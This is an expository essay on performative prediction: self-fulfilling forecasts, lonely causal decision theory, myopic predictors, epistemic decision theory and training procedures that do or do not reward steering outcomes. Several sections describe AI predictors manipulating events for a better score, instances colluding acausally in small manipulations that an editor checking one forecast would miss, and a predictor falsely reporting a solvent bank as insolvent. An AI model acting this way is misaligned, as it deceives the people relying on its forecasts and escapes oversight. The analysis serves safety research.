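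The tickle defence also has a drawback, since it makes an evidential agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares note. By the same reasoning, an evidential predictor that knew its own inclinations would treat the other copy's answer as given and behave like the causal predictor. The defence is less convincing for copies than for the network fault. The fault acts only on the program's inclination, while the other copy also carries out the last step of turning the inclination into an answer. Unless the inclination already determines the answer, completing that step gives the program new evidence about what its copy will say.

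### Lonely causal decision theory

Sealing an answer stops a causal predictor from steering the outcome, but it also prevents anyone from using the forecast in time. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes changing the predictor's reasoning instead, which would work even if the forecast were published. Like an ordinary causal agent, a lonely causal agent evaluates its options with a causal model. But before deciding, it finds every path in the model from its current decision to another agent's decision, or to one of its own future decisions, and cuts the last link in each path. It therefore chooses as though its decision could not affect what other agents do or what it does later.

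In the bank run, a lonely causal predictor ignores the effect of its actual report on the depositors' decisions. It assumes instead that they respond to a report drawn from a fixed prior, a set of probabilities for what it might say. It is therefore an outcome-fixed predictor that gets its fixed probability from a prior over its own reports, like the one that was unsure what it would say and announced 48.9 per cent. Hudson and Treutlein accordingly treat their term "consequence-blind" as equivalent to following the theory this predictor uses. The predictor ignores its links with copies because it is causal, and its influence through readers because it is lonely.

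In the test problems in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, the choice of prior makes no difference. According to the post, it could matter only if the agent can affect a later event both directly and through another agent. Forecast scoring meets this condition because the report enters the score directly and also influences the depositors, who affect the score by causing or avoiding a run. In the bank run, the prior therefore determines the forecast. A commenter on the post pointed out that the definition doesn't specify whether the prior may take account of earlier events, which for the newspaper would include the predictor's past announcements.

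The theory has an advantage over keeping a predictor ignorant of itself. The agent's model of the world can accurately describe how people react to its forecasts, because the agent cuts the causal links from its decision to other people only when it decides. But assuming that it can't influence people makes the agent useless for many ordinary tasks. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* concedes that such an agent can't even ask a person to open a door, because it does not believe that asking would make a difference. If a person grades its answers, it is indifferent between them, since it thinks nothing it says can affect the grade.

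A more serious difficulty for a forecaster is that someone must label the agents in its model. According to the post, the guarantees disappear if the model represents a person as a mechanism with no part marked as an agent. Economic forecasts often represent people this way. A predictor that models a town's depositors as a curve relating announcements to withdrawals would have no decision to disconnect, and would announce that a run is certain. The same would happen if banking software moved the deposits automatically. The theory removes a predictor's incentive to influence agents but leaves its incentive to influence anything else that makes the outcome easier to predict.

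### Predictors that care only about the present question

Another proposed safeguard is a predictor that optimizes only its score on the current question, which writers on AI safety call myopic. It has no incentive to steer its users toward easy questions later, but it may still steer the event it is predicting.

Hudson and Treutlein argue that timeless reasoning can defeat this safeguard. (They call it acausal, a broader term that includes evidential reasoning.) A predictor might give an answer that lowers its own score if the other predictions stay the same. But if every instance of the program reasons the same way, the others give such answers too, so the instances help one another and each may score higher than it otherwise would. Hudson and Treutlein consider this especially likely when the predictor expects more questions to arrive before its present one resolves.

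In a constructed example of the exchange, a newspaper asks a program one question each month, and last month's event is still undecided when the program answers the next question. Each instance can slightly distort its answer to make last month's event more predictable. This lowers its own score by 0.02 points and raises the previous instance's score by 0.05 points.

An instance that reasons causally and cares only about its own question will not lower its own score to help its predecessor, since the benefit goes to another instance. A timeless instance with the same goal will, because if its computation concludes that instances should help their predecessors, the next instance will reach the same conclusion and help it in turn. It loses 0.02 points and gains 0.05. Both instances therefore distort their forecasts, even though they don't communicate or care about each other's scores.

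The reasoning is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce their theory. Two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each can cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, but whatever the other does, defecting pays $1,000 more. Causal agents both defect, while timeless agents both cooperate because each expects the other's reasoning to reach the same conclusion as her own. Neal defends the causal answer here. On his view, an instance that distorted its forecast for the sake of its predecessor would be making a mistake.

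Hudson and Treutlein expect causal and timeless predictors to be dangerous in different ways. A causal predictor would be more likely to make an overt self-fulfilling prophecy at a critical moment. A timeless one could cooperate with past and future copies of itself in a long series of small manipulations. In the monthly example, an editor who checked one forecast at a time would see only ordinary forecasting errors.

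### How alike the instances must be

Timeless reasoning is easiest to apply to exact copies with identical inputs. The monthly instances answer different questions, so their inputs differ, but they need only agree about whether to help. If the next instance reaches the same conclusion with probability c and otherwise doesn't help, the exchange is worthwhile when the expected benefit, 0.05c, is greater than the loss of 0.02, so c must be above 40 per cent. A larger loss or a smaller benefit would raise this threshold.

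When its answer is sealed, a timeless predictor can distort the outcome slightly even if the published copy is only loosely connected to it, but frightening depositors who would otherwise have stayed calm requires a nearly exact connection. Suppose the published copy uses the same computation with probability c and otherwise prints 10 per cent. When c is one half, the predictor reports about 5 per cent, and a run has about a 9.3 per cent chance. It reports 100 per cent only when c is above about 97 per cent, because at lower values there is too great a risk of predicting a run with certainty when the newspaper has printed the reassuring forecast.

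*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a test of such likeness between language models, which counts how often two models choose the same option in multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. One question is whether exact copies should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34.1 per cent of the time. The test separates questions about a model's attitudes from questions about its ability to solve a problem, which is useful because a model could understand timeless decision theory without following it.

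High agreement on such a test would not show that two models would distort their forecasts in the same direction. Most pairs of models will agree that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, but that gives neither model a reason to treat its forecast of a bank run as determining the other's. The relevant similarity is between the computations that produce the forecasts. An instance would have to estimate that similarity, and Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody has a general method for doing so.

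The arrangement also depends on what the instances know about their position. If the last monthly instance knows that no question will follow, it can expect no help and has no reason to give any. The instance before it can foresee this, so it has no reason to help either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier instance. The arrangement works only if each instance is sufficiently unsure whether it is the last. For exact copies, the chance of another question must be above 40 per cent, for the same reason as before.

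In *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post from the research group Redwood Research, Arun describes a procedure that breaks a long forecast into short ones. Some models may respond only to rewards that arrive soon after they answer, so they have little incentive to forecast distant events well. In August, the model predicts what it will say in September about its October forecast of a November election. In September, it predicts the October forecast, and in October, it predicts the election itself. Developers score each answer against the next one and, just as importantly, score the last against the election result.

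Without that last comparison, every instance could answer 50 per cent, match its successor and get a perfect score without knowing anything about the election. Scoring the October answer against the result rewards the October instance for accuracy. The September instance then scores best by predicting what an accurate October instance will answer, and the August instance by predicting what an accurate September instance will answer. Collusion could still raise scores if the published forecasts changed votes and made the result more predictable. Arun is uncertain how serious this risk is, and thinks it would be hard to shape the world just by answering the same question repeatedly, though easier if the forecasts had a lot of influence. The post mentions lonely causal decision theory as a possible remedy but says it would need modification.

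### Whether training would produce timeless reasoning

A predictor might never reason timelessly. Hudson and Treutlein consider predictors trained on historical data, where the predictor's answer can't affect the outcome. They hope that such training will produce causal reasoning by default. However, a sufficiently capable timeless predictor would give the same answers as a causal one on every training example, and so get the same scores. It would behave differently only later, when it had something to gain.

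The data also give no positive reason to expect timeless reasoning. Under a proper scoring rule, a predictor does as well as possible on historical questions by estimating probabilities and reporting them. Hudson and Treutlein point out that this is simpler than calculating which report will score best, since that calculation requires the estimates anyway. Coordinating with other instances would be more complicated still, because the predictor would have to identify those instances, estimate how closely their conclusions match its own and work out how their answers affect its question.

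This makes the monthly exchange less likely to appear than ordinary steering, where a predictor whose answer the newspaper prints needs only a model of how readers react. The exchange could still appear, because a general system might learn to reason about copies for some other purpose and then apply the same reasoning to its forecasts. In the discussion of Hudson and Treutlein's post, one reader asked why not rely on the myopia that training produces by default. The reply was that myopia is probably the default, but no training signal pushes toward it and nobody yet has a way to guarantee or test for it.

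## Whether it can be rational to believe something for the sake of accuracy

A person's beliefs can change the facts they concern, much as a published forecast can. For example, a speaker who expects to stumble over her words is more likely to stumble. In 2013 several philosophers asked whether such a person can rationally believe something partly because of the effect of believing it, if her beliefs as a whole become more accurate. They used the same scoring rules as the theory of forecasting, so they were in effect asking whether an output-conditioned predictor makes any mistake when it announces that a bank run is certain.

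The question belongs to epistemic decision theory, which applies the theory of choice to states of belief. It describes a person by her credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1, and ranks possible sets of credences by their expected accuracy. The theory is based on epistemic consequentialism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* sums up in the slogan "the epistemic good is prior to the epistemic right". On this view, rules for forming beliefs are justified only by leading to accurate beliefs. Its defenders used expected accuracy to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. But Konek and Levinstein (2017) point out in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that the early arguments covered only facts that do not depend on the believer's credences. Early work on scoring rules likewise assumed that forecasts do not affect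 what they predict.

### Greaves's three cases

Hilary Greaves dropped that assumption and tested the theory on imaginary cases. The figures below measure inaccuracy as the sum of squared errors over all the propositions in a case, so lower is better.

In the case called Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and confidence helps him jump. If his credence that he will clear it is x, his chance of clearing it is also x. His expected error is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when x is one half and zero when x is 0 or 1. He can therefore guarantee perfect accuracy by becoming certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail.

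In the Promotion case, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Her expected squared error is therefore 1 − 3x + 3x². This is lowest, at 0.25, when her credence is one half, and it rises to 1 at either extreme, because if she is certain of one outcome, the other happens.

The hardest case involves a garden of imps. Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children wait in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that the first child is there is y, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5y. Suppose Emily believes what she sees, so that y = 1. Each of the ten then has an even chance of coming out, she can do no better than a credence of one half for each, and her expected error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she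 instead persuades herself that no child is in front of her, all ten are certain to come out. She can be certain that they will, and her only error is the 1 she incurs for denying the child. Between these extremes, if she matches her credence to the chances for the other ten, her expected error is

(1 − y)² + 10 × (y/2)(1 − y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y²

which rises all the way from y = 0 to y = 1. Any belief in the visible child makes her less accurate overall.

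The size of this "epistemic bribe" depends on the number of imps. With four in the summerhouse, Emily's expected error is exactly 1 whatever her credence in the child. With fewer than four, believing in the child scores best, and with more than four, denying it does. The best credence also depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, denying the child outright gives an infinite expected loss. Emily does best with a credence of about 6 per cent, which gives an expected loss of about 4.2, compared with 6.9 for full belief. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, one can design a case in which taking the bribe scores best.

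### Why no version of the theory fits

Causal and evidential versions of epistemic decision theory have the same implications in all three cases, because each credence is correlated with the outcome only because it affects the outcome. Under both, Bob should be certain one way or the other, Alice should have a credence of one half, and Emily should deny that the child is there. The two versions diverge in cases like the hidden network fault, where an answer is evidence about the outcome but doesn't affect it. Greaves also examined epistemic counterparts of Newcomb's problem. She found that a variant of the causal version handled most of her cases, but no version she considered matched intuition in all of them.

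The obvious repair is to ignore the effects of belief and assess each credence with the facts held fixed. Emily then has no reason to deny that the child is there. But the repair fails in Promotion, where the unrepaired theory succeeds. Suppose Alice thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of promotion. If she holds that chance fixed while comparing credences, 30 per cent comes out best, even though her boss will respond to it by promoting her with a probability of 70 per cent. Greaves thought one half was the only rational credence here, since only that credence still matches the chance after Alice takes her own belief into account.

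Greaves also argued that a different measure of accuracy would not help, because any reasonable measure combines the accuracy of all a person's beliefs into one total, and enough small gains can outweigh one flagrant error. She concluded that maximising accuracy does not capture what people ordinarily mean by a rational belief.

### Judging the belief instead of the act

Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves confused the state of holding a belief with the act of coming to hold it. They start from Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. Konek and Levinstein hold that an action is good to the extent that it makes the world match a desire, while a belief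 is good to the extent that it matches the world. They infer that a belief is no better for making itself true.

Konek and Levinstein need two further premises to get Alice's case right. The first is that Alice knows her own credences. The second is that when she knows an objective chance, she uses it to estimate how accurate a credence is. If her credence is 30 per cent, she knows that her chance is 70 per cent and ought to prefer a credence of 70 per cent. Konek and Levinstein's test of rationality is whether a person has any such reason to prefer another set of credences to her own, holding the facts as they are now.

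| Case | Best expected accuracy, counting the effects of belief | Rational under the state-based test |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 0% or 100% | Any credence |
| Promotion | 50% | 50% |
| Imps | 0% for the visible child, 100% for each of the others | 100% for the visible child, 50% for each of the others |

The right-hand column lists exactly the self-consistent answers. The test is performative stability applied to beliefs, and a believer who passes it resembles an outcome-fixed predictor with a correct expectation about itself. In both cases, there may be no self-consistent answer. If Alice's boss always promotes her when her credence is below one half and never promotes her otherwise, no credence passes. Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice would then be irrational whatever she believed, and blame the world for putting her in that situation.

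Under the test, Emily should hold beliefs that she knows are less accurate than others she could have adopted. They defend this by comparing her to someone choosing a birthday present for a partner. The giver could buy socks and give her partner a pill that makes her want socks. This guarantees a match, but it does so in the wrong direction, by changing the desire to fit the present. They grant that someone who cared only about accuracy would do best to take the imps' bribe if she could. But they regard that as a practical judgement, like judging whether reading a sister's diary would improve one's knowledge, and they deny that it makes the resulting belief rational.

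The reply depends heavily on Anscombe's distinction. A philosopher who holds that accuracy is valuable however it comes about will not accept that Emily's extra accuracy is of the wrong kind. Konek and Levinstein concede that the premise about known chances also has limits. Their rule for estimating accuracy would give the wrong answer if a bribe rewarded false beliefs about the chances themselves.

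### Accuracy against coherence

Michael Caie argued that accuracy can even favour credences that break the laws of probability. His examples involve propositions that refer to the believer's credence in them. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* gives a causal version, in which a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that she will succeed at a handstand if her credence in success is at most one half, and fail if it is higher. The student needs a credence that she will succeed and another that she won't.

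If her two credences add up to 1, as the laws of probability require, she does best with a credence of one half in each proposition. She will then succeed, with an error of 0.25 on each proposition and 0.5 in total. But she can do better with a credence of one half in success and zero in failure. She still succeeds, her credence in failure is exactly right, and her total error falls to 0.25. Caie concluded that it is sometimes rational to have incoherent credences.

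The usual accuracy argument for coherence, which James M. Joyce developed, supports the opposite conclusion. The coherent credences 0.75 and 0.25 have a lower error than the student's 0.5 and 0 whether she succeeds (0.125 against 0.25) or fails (1.125 against 1.25), as long as the comparison holds success or failure fixed. But if she adopted a credence of 0.75, she would fail, and her error would be 1.125. Joyce and Caie can agree on these numbers. They disagree about whether to judge a belief by its accuracy in a situation where the believer would not hold it.

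Carr reports that Joyce replies to Caie by distinguishing choosing a belief from holding it. Joyce compares the student to someone who is offered a pill that will make her take only one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist should take the pill, because it will lead the predictor to fill the box. But when she later takes one box, she will still be acting irrationally by causal standards. Likewise, the student might do well to give herself incoherent credences, but that would not make them rational.

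In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) discusses a related puzzle she calls the Probabilistic Liar, where a person's credence in a proposition is evidence about whether it is true. She recommends a different response, suspending judgement instead of settling on any credence. Forecasters could do the same only if the people who consult them accept an answer other than a number.

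### Evidence against accuracy

Carr doubts that Joyce's distinction works in cases like Leap. In another handstand example, the student's chance of success equals her credence that she will succeed. Before she learned this, her credence in success, supposing that her chance equalled her credence, was one half. Accuracy favours moving to 0 or 1. A credence of 1 obeys the laws of probability and will be perfectly accurate, so the resulting belief has no fault to weigh against the good choice. The only objection is that nothing the student learned supports moving from one half to 1.

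Carr considers this a sufficient objection. The teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure, and it would be odd if the same evidence supported complete confidence in either but nothing in between. The student might also know from experience that she is the kind of person who remains unsure in such situations. Carr concludes that rational belief follows the evidence and does not aim to bring about accuracy. Carr therefore disagrees with Konek and Levinstein about this student. On their test, any credence is rational once the student holds it, whereas Carr also asks how the student came to hold it.

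Carr identifies a problem for her own position. Rules that hold the facts fixed give credence 1 an expected error of 0.5 in this example, since they give success only an even chance. Yet the student knows that if she adopts credence 1, her error will be zero. The figure of 0.5 measures the distance between the number 1 and the truth across situations in most of which nobody has that credence, so it is not the error she should expect from having it. Carr thinks the fixed-fact rules give better advice but still lack a justification, because their defenders had justified them by appeal to the aim of having accurate beliefs.

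The same criticism applies to self-knowledge. Suppose someone gives even odds to which of two opinions she will hold tomorrow. Under the fixed-fact rules, her best plan is to hold one of them while staying at even odds about which, since this has an expected error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for certainty. But she could plan to be right about her own opinion without losing any accuracy.

Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, also argue that philosophers in the field have confused two projects. They reject, as part of epistemic decision theory, the widely held principle that every probabilistically coherent state of belief should expect itself to be the most accurate. The handstand is a problem for this principle because, if the student counts the effects of her belief, she expects any credence strictly between 0 and 1 to be less accurate than certainty, under every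 reasonable measure of accuracy.

### Accepting the trade

Some philosophers consider the effects of holding a belief when judging whether it is rational, and accept the implications. *Counterfactualism Handout* defends the view that people should believe what would be true if they believed it, and acknowledges the objection that such norms permit bribes. An advantage of this approach is that it assesses a belief by the accuracy the believer would actually get by holding it.

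The case for taking Emily's bribe also assumes that accuracy about ten children can make up for a false belief about one. Someone could reject this assumption and still take the effects of belief into account, by considering one proposition at a time. Emily should then not believe "No child is in front of me", because it would be false even if she believed it. Bob could still become certain that he will clear the chasm, because his certainty would make the belief true.

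### What carries over to a machine's reports

The strongest replies to Greaves do not apply to published reports, because publishing a report is an act. Konek and Levinstein judge acts, including the act of adopting a belief, by their results. Under their theory, a predictor whose only goal is a high expected score should announce that a bank run is certain. Their argument that Emily's denial would be irrational gives no reason to expect a machine to reject a similar trade-off.

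A machine can also take the bribe more easily than Emily. She has to convince herself that a child she can see is not there, whereas a predictor can calculate a 94.6 per cent chance of a run and print 100. Its internal estimate remains accurate and responds to the evidence, as Carr requires of a belief, so only the report is faulty.

The arithmetic of the imps also applies to published predictions. Suppose a newspaper asks a program whether the town's bank is solvent today and whether each of ten shops will close this month. The program's data establish that the bank is solvent. If the newspaper prints that the bank is certainly solvent, each shop has an even chance of closing. If it prints that the bank is certainly insolvent, suppliers stop giving credit and every shop closes. A program that minimises its total squared error will call the bank insolvent, for an error of 1 on the bank and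 none on the shops, instead of 0.25 on each shop, or 2.5 in total. This is worse than exaggerating the chance of a run, because the false statement is about a present fact and publishing it doesn't make it true. A myopic program, scored separately on each answer, would have no incentive to give a false answer about the bank.

Caie's problem also arises for predictors. In the pandemic example, an outbreak occurs exactly when the announced probability is at most one half. Suppose developers ask a predictor for the probability of an outbreak and the probability of no outbreak, score it by the sum of the squared errors, and show policymakers only the first number. The predictor scores best by answering 50 per cent for an outbreak and zero for no outbreak. Requiring the two answers to add up to 100 per cent would prevent this incoherence, but there would still be no correct forecast.

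A norm for assertion fits reports more closely than a norm for belief. *Counterfactualism Handout* mentions a proposal by Barnett that a person may assert whatever would be sufficiently likely to be true if she asserted it. In the bank run example, announcing that a run is certain makes a run 94.6 per cent likely, and announcing that there will be no run makes it 91.9 per cent likely that there won't be one. If 90 per cent is likely enough, the newspaper may assert either, and the norm gives it no reason to choose the announcement that saves the bank.

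The state-based test is still a useful standard for the reports a designer should want, but it doesn't describe how a machine rewarded for its score will behave. Emily's case also differs from the newspaper's because the imps respond to her beliefs, while depositors respond only to what the newspaper prints. If developers measured a predictor's internal estimates and acted on them, those estimates would also influence events, and rewarding accuracy could then distort the estimates as well as the reports.

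## Which training procedures reward influencing the outcome

A developer who trains a predictor chooses both a score and a procedure that adjusts the predictor to raise that score. Two procedures can use the same score and the same events and still adjust the predictor differently. In the bank run example, an announcement of 90 per cent is exactly right, but a higher one would score better. Some procedures leave the announcement at 90 per cent, while others raise it.

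### The two parts of the gradient

Most training follows a gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the predictor's answer changes. On the scale where a perfect forecast scores 1, the expected quadratic score for announcing p when the event has probability q is

S(p, q) = 1 − 2p² + 4pq − 2q

If p rises slightly while q stays the same, the score changes at the rate 4(q − p). If q rises while p stays the same, it changes at the rate 4p − 2. For a published forecast q is f(p), so a small rise in p also moves q, by f′(p) times as much. The whole gradient is therefore

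4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2)f′(p)

This applies the earlier expression for strictly proper rules to the quadratic rule. The first part, the accuracy term, pulls the announcement towards the event's probability. The second part, the steering term, is zero if the forecaster has no influence on the event, or if she announces 50 per cent, since her score is then the same whether or not the event happens.

The table gives both terms for the bank run. A positive number pushes the announcement up and a negative number pushes it down.

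| Announced chance of a run | Accuracy term | Steering term | Whole gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.208 | −0.197 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 0 | −0.640 | −0.640 |
| 50% | −0.096 | 0 | −0.096 |
| 55% | −0.047 | 0.249 | 0.202 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.024 | 1.024 |
| 100% | −0.216 | 0.530 | 0.314 |

A procedure that follows only the accuracy term ends at 10 per cent if it starts below 60, and at 90 per cent if it starts above. One that follows the whole gradient, including the steering term, ends at about 3 per cent if it starts below about 52, and at 100 per cent if it starts above. The steering term therefore makes the final forecast more extreme, and it can also reverse the direction in which the forecast moves. For example, a predictor that starts at 55 per cent falls to 10 without the term but rises to 100 with it.

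### Training on a fixed record

In supervised learning on historical data, the outcome y is already recorded as 0 or 1. The gradient for one example is 4(y − p), with no steering term, because the event was over before the predictor answered. Such data cannot distinguish an output-conditioned predictor from an outcome-fixed one, no matter how many examples it contains.

Hudson and Treutlein also distinguish a predictor that maximises its expected accuracy when it answers from one that maximises its accuracy once the question resolves. On historical data, the predictor can't act between the answer and the outcome, so the two behave identically and the data leaves open which one training produces. If the second kind later gained some way to act in that interval, it would try to make its earlier forecast come true. For example, it could forecast the bank run honestly and then work to cause it.

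Training may still favour the harmless predictor, because reporting an estimate is simpler than working out which report will score best. Treutlein and Hudson describe a possible trained system that learns a good model of the world and a habit of matching its answers to that model. It never learns to improve its score by changing events, because doing so was not rewarded in training.

There are several reasons to doubt this. A preference for simplicity is only a tendency, and the gradient does not penalise a predictor that compares announcements needlessly and then picks the honest one. The argument also assumes that the predictor must learn to make that comparison from scratch, but a general system that has learned to choose actions by their consequences for other tasks already has most of the machinery and might reuse it. The predictor does not need examples of its own influence either,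 since it could learn from old newspapers and bank records, as in the 2012 discussion, that forecasts affect events. Hudson and Treutlein themselves think that a predictor that ignores all the effects of its answers is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training process that would make it more likely.

The simplicity argument is strongest for a system trained only to forecast from old data, and much weaker for a language model that developers have also trained to pursue goals.

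### Live training and the stop-gradient

Suppose the newspaper now trains its predictor on live events. It prints an announcement, waits to see whether a run occurs, and moves the predictor a small step along the gradient 4(y − p). Averaged over the possible outcomes, the step is proportional to 4(f(p) − p), which is the accuracy term alone. The steering term is absent even though the announcement affects y.

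The reason is that the training software calculates how the score would change if p changed and y stayed the same. It holds y fixed because p affects y through the depositors, and the software has no formula for their behavior. In Treutlein and Hudson's terms, the procedure averages the gradients of individual scores instead of taking the gradient of the average score. Only the gradient of the average score includes the effect of p on how often runs occur.

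Programmers can also remove the steering term deliberately with a stop-gradient, which common machine learning libraries provide as a single instruction. Suppose a predictor contains its own model of the depositors, and training adjusts the announcement against that model. The software can then follow the effect of p through the modelled reaction, so the steering term returns. A stop-gradient removes it by passing the modelled probability forward while treating its rate of change as zero. Ordinary live training with real depositors has the same effect, because the software cannot follow p through their reaction.

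Repeated retraining moves the announcement further than a small step does. The newspaper repeats one announcement until it has seen enough similar cases to measure how often runs follow, then replaces the announcement with that frequency. Each round turns p into f(p). Starting from 50 per cent, the announcements fall to 47.6, 44.6, 41.0, 36.7 and 31.7, and reach 10.7 after eleven rounds. Starting from 70 per cent, they climb as the forecasts of the two self-unaware predictors did, and reach 89.1 after twelve rounds. The depositors and the scoring rule are the same in both cases, so the starting point alone determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

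The slope of f determines which self-consistent answers retraining can reach. At 10 per cent the slope is 0.4, so a small error shrinks to four tenths of its size each round. At 90 per cent the slope is 0.64, so a small error shrinks more slowly. At 60 per cent the slope is 1.225, so any error grows, and a predictor stays there only if it starts exactly there.

Treutlein and Hudson prove that sufficiently small steps converge to a nearby self-consistent answer whenever the slope of f there is less than 1, even if it is steeply negative, whereas full retraining needs a slope between −1 and 1. Suppose drivers react so strongly to a traffic forecast that a forecast of p makes the chance of a jam 1 − 1.5p, or zero once p exceeds two thirds. The self-consistent forecast is 40 per cent. Full retraining from 41 per cent gives 38.5, then 42.3, then 36.6, and the swings widen until the forecast alternates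 between 0 and 100. If the service instead moves its forecast only a fifth of the way towards the observed frequency each time, the error halves at every step.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe several variants with the same incentives, including one that fits each new forecast to the average of all past outcomes. They also warn that live training may fail to settle, and that a system rewarded only for accuracy during training may pursue something else afterwards. Taking the steering term out of the gradient removes one reason for a predictor to learn to steer, but it doesn't guarantee what the predictor learns.

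### Regret and prediction markets

Another branch of learning theory judges a predictor by its regret, which is how much more some rival would have scored over time. The result depends on how the rival is scored. Oesterheld and colleagues score it on the events that followed the predictor's announcements, so the rival's own forecasts don't affect the outcomes. The rival is given the probabilities those announcements produced, but not how each event turned out. They prove that the predictor's average regret shrinks to zero if and only if its average error does.

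Jagadeesan and colleagues used a different definition in 2022, which scores the rival on the events its own forecasts would have produced. Under that definition, a predictor must find the performatively optimal report to avoid regret. In the bank run, the two definitions rank the same forecasts in opposite orders:

| Announcement, repeated every round | Regret per round, events held fixed | Regret per round, rival's own events |
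|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.072 |
| 100% | 0.006 | 0 |

A developer who promises a "no-regret" forecaster could therefore mean an honest one or one that ruins the bank to improve its score. Even the first definition does not require the forecaster to settle on one forecast. A forecaster that announced 10 per cent in some months and 90 per cent in others would have no regret, because each announcement would be right when made.

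A prediction market reduces the steering term by dividing influence among many people. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, the public forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their shares of the capital, and each trader receives a score for her own forecast. If a trader holds a share w, the gradient of her score under the quadratic rule is

4(f(m) − p) + (4p − 2)w f′(m)

where p is her forecast and m is the market's. The steering term is now only w times as large. Take the earlier event with a self-consistent forecast of 60 per cent and a slope of 0.25, for which a lone predictor announces 65. Ten equal traders would settle on about 60.3 per cent, and a hundred on about 60.03.

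This no longer holds when one trader is large. If one trader holds half the capital and thousands of small ones share the rest, the large trader forecasts 61.7 per cent and the small traders forecast 60.2, which is the true chance. The market's average is 61.0, which is less accurate than almost every trader's own forecast. An observer might do better by reading the small traders' forecasts, but Treutlein and Hudson point out that if everyone did that, those forecasts would influence events instead of the market's average, and the model would no longer apply. The model also assumes that traders know f, move once and have no private information, none of which is true of a real market.

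### Retraining when the influence is strong

The guarantees for repeated retraining require the predictor's influence to be limited. Hardt considers stronger influence, again using the platform that predicts how long visitors will watch its videos. Suppose visitors would watch a video for 5 minutes because of its quality alone, and each predicted minute now adds two minutes of watching. A prediction of 10 minutes leads them to watch for 25. Retraining then raises the prediction to 25, which leads them to watch for 55, and with further retraining both the predictions and the watch times grow without limit.

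Hardt's remedy is regularisation, which penalises large predictions. If the penalty is δ times the square of the prediction, each round of retraining produces a prediction equal to the observed average divided by 1 + δ. When δ is 4 and the current prediction is f minutes, the next prediction is (5 + 2f) / 5. The predictions converge to 1.67 minutes, and the remaining distance shrinks by 60 per cent each round.

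The prediction of 1.67 minutes is badly wrong, since visitors then watch for 8.33 minutes, five times as long. But a video of twice the quality gets a prediction of 3.33 minutes, so the platform still ranks the two correctly and in the right proportion. Hardt calls quality the stable signal and shows that regularised retraining recovers its direction, though not its size, however strong the platform's influence. If only the ranking matters, rescaling all the predictions to a standard overall size after each round has the same effect. Where the platform's display order accounts for 90 per cent of clicks and quality for 10, a bound on the remaining error in direction falls by a tenth each round.

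The ranking is reliable only if the platform influences all videos equally. Suppose a second video has a quality of 4 minutes, but each predicted minute adds three. Under the same penalty, its prediction settles at 2 minutes, and it outranks the better video. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, and he notes that the stable prediction may then point in a different direction from quality.

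The platform can also measure its influence and correct for it. Without the penalty, three successive predictions are 10, 25 and 55 minutes. The first increase of 15 minutes leads to a second increase of 30, so each predicted minute adds two minutes to the next prediction. Subtracting that influence from the second prediction gives the quality, 25 − 2 × 10 = 5 minutes. This works only if neither the quality nor the influence changes between rounds.

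Regularisation suits a video platform better than a newspaper that publishes forecasts, because the newspaper's readers need the actual probability, not just its rank. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regularisation for forecasts because a penalised scoring rule is no longer proper, so it would reward misreporting even on events the forecaster can't affect.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If a tenth of each new training set is fresh human text and the latest model wrote the rest, the model's distance from the human text falls by a tenth each round. If developers instead keep all the old data and add new text in those proportions, the distance falls far more slowly, and halving it eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about a thousand. Both results assume that the fresh text is independent of the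 models, which is doubtful once the model-written text people read influences what they write.

### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo's method for learning accurate social forecasts also omits the steering term. One version records its past errors, y − p, and gives more weight to those from forecasts similar to the one it is considering. It then looks for a forecast at which the weighted errors sum to zero. If the sum is still positive at 100 per cent, meaning that similar forecasts have been too low, it announces 100 per cent. If the sum is still negative at zero, it announces zero. The guaranteed limit on its average error halves each time the number of observations quadruples. For many collections of tests, the computation is little harder than for events that forecasts cannot affect.

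Perdomo then shows that a forecaster with this kind of accuracy can still have a large squared error. In his example, the event's probability is one percentage point above the announcement if the announcement is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no announcement matches the probability it produces. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 per cent and slightly above it passes every test that varies continuously with the forecast. But her expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecaster could get in this example. Announcing zero would lower the event's probability to 1 per cent and the error to 0.01, and announcing 100 per cent would give the same error.

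Perdomo concludes that a good social forecast has to steer the events it describes as well as match them. The example supports the narrower point that forecasts can be accurate and still leave the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss. He acknowledges that a broader aim than accuracy would have to enter through the choice of loss function, which brings back the problem of specifying what people want.

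### Reinforcement learning on realised scores

Reinforcement learning treats the announcement as an action. The predictor draws an announcement at random from a set of learned probabilities, the newspaper prints it, and the training procedure makes announcements that scored well more likely. Let π(p) be the probability of announcing p. The average score is

J = Σ π(p) S(p, f(p))

Training can change only the probabilities π(p), so the gradient of J is

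∇J = Σ ∇π(p) S(p, f(p))

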